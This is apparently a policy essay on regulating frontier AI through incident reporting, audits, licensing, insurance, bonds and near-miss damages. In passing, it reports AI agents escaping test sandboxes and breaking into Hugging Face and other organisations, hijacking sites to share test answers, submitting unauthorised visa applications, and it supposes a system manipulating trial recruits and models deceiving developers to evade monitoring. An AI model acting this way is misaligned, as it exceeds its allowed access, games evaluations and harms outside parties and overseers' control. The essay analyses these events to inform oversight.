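- California cut its maximum fine from $10m to $1m and took contractors out of its whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.
- An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, a date that the committee chose to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them at all.

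Neither law lets victims sue a developer for breaking it. They still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which excludes many of the warnings a regulator would most want.

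The federal proposals use a wider definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. Obernolte and Trahan added deception seven weeks later, when they turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as a loss of control.

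The size of the fine affects whether a company reports. Suppose news of an incident would cost a developer $50m in lost customers, and there is an even chance that it will come out anyway. If the developer reports, it loses $50m. If it keeps quiet and the maximum fine is $1m, it expects to lose $25m in customers and $0.5m in fines, so it keeps quiet. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $1m for each day that a violation continues. After 200 days of silence, the expected fine would be $100m and the total expected loss $125m, so the developer should report. (A confidential report, which the bill allows, would also cost it fewer customers.)

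But the bill's 72 hours start only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models only because it went back and looked. A law that requires reporting should therefore also require companies to keep records and search them, or give that job to an outsider.

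### Who checks the developer's work

Audits supply that outsider, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act includes two kinds. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. If a company promised one week of testing and did one week, the auditor would give it a clean report, but the verifier could object that one week was too short.

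The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask the verifier to soften it first. It would also examine models the company used only internally.

The usual weakness of audits is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Suppose a verifier earns $20m a year from a developer and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the contract if it writes a harsh report. Writing one would then reduce its expected income next year by $6m, while a soft report would cost it nothing unless something went wrong.

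There is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and their work is checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Those audits were close to useless, because auditors routinely reported readings just below the limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in 2013 in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

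The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. A developer could not own a stake in its auditor or make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But developers would still choose their verifiers. Assigning verifiers by lot would come closer to the Gujarat system, though so few firms are qualified that each draw might be between only two or three.

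Industry groups object to the access that auditors would need. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a warning from Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, that the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. The July text lets developers keep documents on their own premises and stop auditors from copying them. That seems a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, provided auditors can still see everything they ask for.

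### The White House deadline of 31 December is voluntary

The largest developers plan to hire outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor test them, and form a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether Congress should later make these steps law.

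The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed them with the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
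- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company that misses these dates breaks no law. A company can also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

The government does have ways to punish a company that ignores it. In October, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, an incident that a State Department spokesman described to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force is also building a system for companies to report such incidents.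 In June, the government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, so developers know that officials can act without a new law.

Informal pressure of this kind may well get auditors into companies sooner than Congress could. But it depends on officials' moods and priorities, and outsiders can't tell what a company has to do to satisfy them. Other parts of the system are just as opaque. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A June executive order led to a broader voluntary framework for reviewing models, but the administration still hadn't published it by September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,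 asked Trump to publish it.

### A duty of care before anyone is hurt

A duty of care requires the developer to behave reasonably, without listing what that involves. In ordinary negligence law, nobody can enforce the duty until a breach causes harm. A legislature can instead let the state enforce the duty before any harm occurs, as New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have done. A Senate discussion draft would impose a federal duty of care on AI developers.

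Such a duty covers precautions that no official thought of, but the state has to prove that a reasonable developer would have taken them, which makes the expected fine uncertain. Under New York's original maximum of $10m for a first violation, a developer would have bought the $6m precaution only if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above 60 per cent. For a repeat violation, with a maximum of $30m, the threshold would have been 20 per cent. Today's maximums are $1m and $3m, so a developer would not buy the precaution even if it were certain to pay the full fine.

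Kolstad and colleagues showed that this kind of vagueness can also lead companies to take too little care. Official guidance and a few early cases brought over clear failures would help.

The FRONTIER Act's test for adequate safeguards would let developers skip precautions that are worth their cost. Verifiers would judge a developer's safeguards by whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has $10bn of expected benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5tn of harm. Its expected harm is $5bn, so it passes. If another $100m of security work would halve the risk, that work would prevent $2.5bn of expected harm, but the model would pass without it. A better test would be whether any further precaution would prevent more harm than it cost, which is the test in Shavell's model of care.

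### Binding standards and the EU AI Act

With a binding standard, the government decides what is good enough. In September, ARI (2026) and many other groups asked the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A binding standard also makes the state's case easier to prove, because the state only has to show that the developer didn't meet the requirement. The developer knows exactly what it has to do, but it may do nothing more, even after the standard has gone out of date.

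The EU AI Act is the closest existing law to a binding standard for frontier models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

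Those last duties are broad, so the European Commission had experts draft a more detailed code of practice. A developer can follow the code as a simple way to show that it complies, but if it rejects the code, it has to show that its own methods are adequate. Experts can revise the details without amending the act, which is roughly the approach that Kaplow's analysis supports for a technology that changes quickly.

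Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw it from the European market.

The act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. It shows a practical weakness of binding standards, since a government can pass a strict law long before there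 is clear guidance on how to comply with it.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to this approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes federal safety requirements with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The proposal would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

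Evaluators inside a company could watch a model from the start of its training, whereas an outside tester may see it only in the last weeks before release. But inside evaluators might come to sympathise with the company, as bank examiners sometimes have, so the government would need to rotate them. A limit on capability growth would be much harder to write, because officials would have to measure capability well enough to tell a company that it had exceeded the limit, and even developers disagree about how to measure it.

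### Approval before release

A licensing rule bars a developer from releasing a model until it gets approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this for advanced models. An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have made developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Licensing was once popular in the industry. Before the political mood changed, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS.

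The burden of proof can determine whether a company may release a model. Suppose tests leave officials thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. If the government has to prove the danger on the balance of probabilities, which means showing a chance above 50 per cent, the company can release the model. If the company has to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, it can't. The two rules lead to the same decision for models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but to opposite decisions for models in between, which may include many frontier models.

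A licence also gives a developer a reason to research the safety of its product, because it has to produce evidence of safety before it can sell anything. If the penalty is a fine instead, a company gains from not knowing about a danger.

But licensing works only if officials have the capacity to examine what they license. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposal for testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose the agency can properly examine ten models a year and developers want to release 50. If the agency's silence counts as approval after 60 days, as it did under the American drug law of 1938, 40 models are released without proper examination, whereas if silence counts as refusal, 40 useful products are delayed.

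A licence to release a model also doesn't cover models that the developer keeps to itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before a release licence would have been needed. To prevent such accidents, a licence would have to cover training or internal use, which would involve officials much more in a company's daily work.

### Why blocking a release may matter more than a fine

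Anthropic reported revenue of $17bn for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185m a day. At that rate, it takes in $1m, the maximum fine under SB 53, in just under eight minutes.

The European fine is far larger, but it depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in about $4bn in 2025, so the maximum fine imposed in 2026 would be about $120m, or less than 16 hours of its 2026 revenue. The faster a company grows, the smaller such a fine is relative to its current revenue.

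Suppose a new model would raise the same company's revenue by 10 per cent. Blocking the model for a month would cost the company about $570m in sales, or 570 times California's maximum penalty. Even if customers made nine-tenths of those purchases later, the company would lose $57m, and rivals might permanently win over some of its customers during the delay.

A block also works on a judgment-proof company, and on managers who expect to leave before a penalty is imposed. And it can stop the harm, which a fine can't do once the model is on the market.

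A power to issue emergency orders still needs a penalty behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking such an order could cost a developer up to $10m a day, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A company earning $185m a day could pay that and keep selling. The threat of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully broke an order is a more serious deterrent.

Because a block is so disruptive, officials may be reluctant to use it, particularly against a product that hospitals and banks depend on. They may also use it for bad reasons, such as punishing a company that criticised the president. A temporary order like the one in Anthropic's June framework would reduce both problems. Fines remain useful for smaller breaches, where stopping a model would harm the public more than the breach did.

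### How the three main federal bills differ

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in what happens when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous.

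Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the government found grounds for an emergency order. Trahan has revised the bill since July, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would give officials much better information, through the evaluators inside companies, and more power to set requirements. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI. The MONITOR Act would keep an uncertain model off the market until the developer got approval.

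The FRONTIER Act is probably the easiest for a government with few experts to run, since private verifiers would do most of the work. The MONITOR Act offers the most protection against a catastrophe if the agency is competent, but it would also cause the most delay if the agency is not. None of these bills was close to becoming law. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

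### Would these rules crush small developers?

Small companies object that they can't spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars of sales, as a large developer can. If an annual audit cost $5m, it would equal a quarter of the AI budget of a company that spends $20m a year on AI, but 1.5 per cent for one that spends $333m.

These laws and bills exempt small companies from the expensive duties. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the annual audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1bn on AI over three years and had more than $50m of revenue. The requirement to use a licensed verifier applies only above $10bn of spending and $5bn of revenue. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers with more than $500m of annual revenue.

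This mostly answers the objection, but it leaves a gap. A company could raise $2bn, train a frontier model, sell nothing and escape the main duties under all three. It might also have spent too much of its money to pay damages, so the developers least affected by liability would face the weakest advance rules. A test based only on spending would close the gap, since a company that spends $1bn on AI does so deliberately. The July text would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't respond if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

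### Does the government know enough?

The objection about expertise is strongest against detailed standards and licences. As Anthropic argued over SB 1047, a new agency could easily require the wrong things. It would also have to hire people whom AI companies can pay many times more.

One reply is to let private verifiers do the technical work. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Officials would then need to know enough to license the verifiers and to notice when one was doing a bad job. The 737 MAX case suggests that even this takes real expertise.

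Another reply is that there are few companies to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a private market built from scratch. A team of 200 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100m a year. That is a lot for a civil service but about half a day of Anthropic's revenue, and fees on developers could cover it. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

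Officials who lack expertise also have a reason to start with rules that help them gain it. Requiring companies to report incidents, keep records and give auditors access helps officials learn what goes wrong, and enforcing these requirements takes little technical judgement.

### State laws and a federal law

Developers complain that 50 states could each write different rules. Preemption, by which federal law displaces state law, would give them a single set.

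Differences between state laws are a modest problem for disclosure. A company that must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can report it to both states within 72 hours. It can also publish one framework that satisfies both laws, which are now nearly the same. The complaint about differing laws is much stronger for licences. If California approved a model and New York refused it, the developer would have to block users in New York or give up the release, so one state could in effect decide for the whole country.

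Preemption can also leave a gap in the law. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which Bullock praised with reservations.

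Timing remained a problem because the July text would give developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If state law lapsed on the day Congress acted, developers could spend that year with neither a state nor a federal duty to publish one. The licensed verifiers would start later still, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have another year after the first licence. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

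By December the debate had shifted towards a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. ARI and its allies had asked the Senate for one, Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Transformer reports that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Rules would be less uniform under a floor, but states could try stricter ones while Congress learns which of them work. Congress could still reserve the power to block a model for the federal government, since conflicts between states over blocking would do the most damage.

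## Make liability act before harm: insurance, bonds and near-miss damages

Advance rules such as SB 53 don't compensate victims, so people harmed by an AI system still have to sue under ordinary liability law. That law gives a developer too little reason to be careful if it can't pay, if nobody sues, or if the harm would be too large for any court to deal with. Legislators can reduce these problems by making the developer pay earlier, through an insurance premium, a bond, or extra damages after an accident that could have been far worse.

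### What victims can claim now

Most American claims against an AI developer over an accident would depend on negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three cases that a developer might lose. In one, researchers ask a model under test to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a developer releases a model without checking how criminals could misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm. In each case, the victims would have to show that the developer took too little care and that this caused their loss. Courts have decided few cases of this kind, and most claims settle before a judgment that could guide other developers.

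In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to dynamite and pet tigers. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar argument. But the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to a technology they consider useful. Product liability can also be strict, but American courts have mostly treated software as a product only when it is part of a physical object.

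The European Union once planned to make these cases easier. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to the legal publisher Chambers. A new Product Liability Directive does part of the same job. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. (It usually has a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter a great deal for AI.)

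Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctions or breaks a mandatory safety requirement, such as one in the AI Act. Breaking a rule set in advance therefore makes a later lawsuit easier to win. But only individuals can claim compensation, for losses such as an injury or damage to their own property, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in.

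### What the incidents of 2026 cost

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet, except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, where they took about 17,000 actions. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

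According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's agents had already hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share answers to a test. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because somebody had left the test environments connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also hacked other companies.

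The known damage was modest. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the models had compromised, replaced its passwords and keys, and hired outside investigators, according to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*. Suppose this cost $5m. Hugging Face could sue to recover the money under the main American law against hacking. Cohen and colleagues think a company might count as reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it a route to the internet. But the law's recklessness provision applies to someone who enters a computer intentionally, and no court has decided whose intention matters when an AI model does it.

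Even if OpenAI were certain to have to pay $5m in damages, the amount would be too small to change much. If it could have prevented the attack by spending $6m on better monitoring, it would have saved money by skipping the monitoring and paying the damages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Hugging Face would not take legal action for now, though he wanted some way to hold such companies accountable (Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026)).

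### State attorneys general can sue when victims don't

American states have also begun to sue AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

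Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits are mainly about ChatGPT's conversations with children and vulnerable adults, but the states also accuse OpenAI of creating hacking agents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

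California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about the hacking itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper monitoring, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". No court has ruled on these claims.

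California is asking for court orders and civil penalties rather than damages. If it wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to run its next test, so a lawsuit over past harm could lead to something close to an advance rule. A developer can't tell beforehand how large a penalty to plan for, because the size depends on how the court counts violations. California's consumer law allows up to $2,500 for each one. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5bn if it counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards.

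State lawsuits can lead to very large payments. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement of nearly every state's claims over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general had started suing in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and many of the teenagers had grown up by the time Meta settled.

### Compulsory insurance makes a poor company act like a rich one

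A judgment-proof company ignores the part of the harm that it can't pay for. If the law makes the company insure against the whole harm, the insurer has to pay that part and will charge the company for it.

The company in the earlier example is worth $60m and has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100m of harm, or a 2 per cent chance if it buys a $6m precaution. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payments, is $10m for $100m of cover, or $2m with the precaution. The company buys the precaution because it saves $8m on the premium by spending $6m.

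But if victims sue only half the time, the insurer expects to pay half as much. Taking the precaution then cuts the premium from $5m to $1m, and the $4m saving is less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it. Insurance therefore ensures that a company can pay damages, but doesn't stop it from escaping lawsuits. If the law also doubles the damages and requires $200m of cover, the company has the right incentive again.

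| Situation of the company worth $60m | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving | Does it spend $6m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, victims always sue | $6m | $1.2m | $4.8m | No |
| $100m of cover, victims always sue | $10m | $2m | $8m | Yes |
| $100m of cover, victims sue half the time | $5m | $1m | $4m | No |
| $200m of cover and doubled damages, victims sue half the time | $10m | $2m | $8m | Yes |
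| $100m of cover, victims always sue, but the insurer can't see the precaution | $10m | $10m | $0 | No |

Doubled damages may require a change in the law, because some states, including California, don't let companies insure against punitive damages. The ban is meant to make the company itself bear the punishment. That makes sense when the company can afford the damages, but when it can't, the ban removes the insurer, the only party with both the money to pay them and a reason to check on safety.

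The last row of the table shows moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. If the insurer can't tell whether the company bought the precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The company then saves nothing by being careful, and has less reason to take care than it would without insurance. So an insurer has to inspect its customers, set conditions, or leave them with part of the loss.

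Leaving the company with part of the loss works well in this example. Suppose the company pays the first $60m of any damages and the law requires insurance only for the remaining $40m. If the insurer can see the precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $4m to $0.8m and the company's own expected payments from $6m to $1.2m, so the total saving is still $8m. If the insurer can't see the precaution, the company still saves $4.8m, as it would without insurance. This works only if the company keeps the $60m instead of paying it out to shareholders.

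### Can anybody price a catastrophe that has never happened?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. They can learn from millions of car crashes, but there have been no AI catastrophes. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff examine this problem in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using lessons from cybersecurity.

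Insurance against hacking was slow to work as a form of regulation. For years, many insurers sold policies based on a questionnaire. After ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021, they raised prices sharply and began to require basic protections such as a second login step. Insurers eventually improved their customers' security, but they learned what to require by paying claims. They could learn about ordinary AI accidents the same way, but not about a disaster that bankrupts them the first time it happens.

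Fear of lawsuits can also deprive insurers of information they need. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told data breach investigators not to write a full report, in case victims obtained it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Cohen and colleagues, however, advise developers to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, because a documented risk assessment can help defend them against a charge of recklessness.

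An insurer that underestimates the risk also gives too small a discount for safety. If the insurer in the running example thought the chance of harm was 5 per cent without the precaution and 1 per cent with it, the premium would fall by only $4m. Competition makes this mistake more likely. If three insurers estimate the fair premium at $5m, $10m and $15m, the company will buy from the first, even if the second insurer's estimate is right.

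Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a well-designed mandate could reduce harm despite these doubts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to treat safety as a box-checking exercise. But insurers have also enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't the company's customers, since customers who are hurt can already take their business elsewhere.

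Trout would therefore require insurance only from a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Having only one insurer would prevent insurers from competing to underestimate the risk. Members of a mutual also have a reason to watch one another, because they share the losses. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. If a developer paid a $10m premium to its own captive, both the money and the risk would stay within the group.

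A mutual might be lenient with its owners, and it would still have to set prices without a record of losses. Insurers have done that before. When commercial nuclear power began in the United States in the 1950s, they had no accidents to study, but they still pooled their money and offered $60m of cover for each plant. That was far less than the $7bn of damage that a 1957 government report estimated for the worst possible accident. Congress capped the operators' liability that year and promised public money on top of the insurance.

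An AI accident, too, might cost more than insurers can pay. The American property and casualty industry has roughly $1tn of capital, most of which it needs for fires, storms and car crashes. Neither the developer nor its insurer could pay for a $5tn disaster. Compulsory insurance is much more promising for harms of $1bn or $10bn, where it could make a developer that couldn't pay the damages itself as careful as one that could.

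### What happened when Texas required bonds

A bond is money that a company sets aside, or gets another firm to guarantee, before it starts a hazardous activity. If the company leaves damage behind, the government takes the money. The guarantor, called a surety, can demand repayment from the company, so the company still bears the loss if it has any assets. A surety therefore looks closely at a company's finances and record, and may refuse one that seems likely to go bankrupt.

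Judson Boomhower studied a requirement of this kind in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Oil and gas producers have to plug their wells when they finish with them, because an open well can pollute groundwater. A producer that went bankrupt could leave that job to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring bonds from producers that had avoided them. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, up to 99 with a $50,000 bond, and 100 or more with a $250,000 bond.

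Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates were spread over the year for reasons unrelated to safety, so Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet. About 6 per cent of producers left the market at once. They were mostly small, and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut their oil output by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest 20 per cent did not change theirs. Environmental results, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

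This fits Akey and Appel's finding that pollution rose when American parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. In Texas, pollution fell when companies could leave less of the bill to others. The Texas bonds were also small, which suggests that a bond doesn't have to cover the worst possible accident to be useful. Much of its benefit can come from keeping out companies with nothing to lose.

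A bond might do the same for AI. If a surety charged 2 per cent a year, a $1bn bond would cost a healthy developer $20m, which is little compared with the cost of training frontier models. A developer running out of money would pay much more, or find no surety at all. That would deal with the company that most worries critics of liability, one with a dangerous model and no money. But a bond would hardly affect a developer worth $2tn, which already has far more than $1bn to lose. It could also exclude a careful start-up that hadn't yet raised much money. And nobody knows what it would cost to clean up after an AI model, whereas a surety in Texas knows roughly what it costs to plug a well.

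### Charge for the disaster that nearly happened

Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of such harms after a near miss, an event that did little damage but could have done far more. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people in ways nobody intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do something much worse. Weil would use punitive damages to make the developer pay for that risk as well.

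The extra damages for a near miss should be *D/N*, where *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do and *N* is the number of near misses for each catastrophe. Suppose a programme of tests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5tn catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. There are then 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, so each near miss should cost the developer $5bn. The developer's expected payment is 1 per cent of $5bn, or $50m, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

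Suppose a $20m precaution would halve both risks. With ordinary damages of $5m for a near miss, it saves the developer $25,000 in expected damages. If the catastrophe would also destroy the developer, a $2tn company, halving that risk is worth another $10m to its shareholders, but the total is only about half the precaution's cost. Near-miss damages add $25m to the saving, so the developer buys the precaution.

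Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are rare. With only ten near misses for each catastrophe, the developer would owe $500bn per near miss, which few companies could pay. In that case, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as for new medicines.

The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event that near-miss damages are for, since agents that can break into one company might do the same to a hospital or a power grid. But the award would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows:

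| Chance that an attack like this one becomes a $5tn disaster | Near-miss damages | Compared with $5m of actual damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5bn | 1,000 times as much |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50m | 10 times as much |
| 1 in 10 million | $500,000 | A tenth as much |

A jury would have to choose a row after hearing experts whose estimates differed by a factor of thousands. A legislature could avoid that by setting fixed amounts in advance, such as $50m whenever a model escapes a test and enters an outsider's computers. Fixed amounts would be crude, because a developer would owe the same for a harmless visit to a wiki as for an attack on a hospital, but it would know the amount before deciding how to run the test.

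Fixed penalties would also avoid some constitutional problems. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages can rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual damages, which would limit the award in this example to under $50m. In 2007 it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and near-miss damages largely concern such people. A civil penalty that the developer paid to the state would probably face fewer obstacles, though courts can also strike down grossly excessive penalties.

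A more basic problem is that near misses are also warnings, and a developer that has to pay for them will want fewer people to know about them. According to *Media Monitor*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require reports on incidents with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1bn of damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) urges legislators to close the gap. Near-miss damages would therefore need to come with a wider duty to report, and with a large discount on the damages for developers that came forward.

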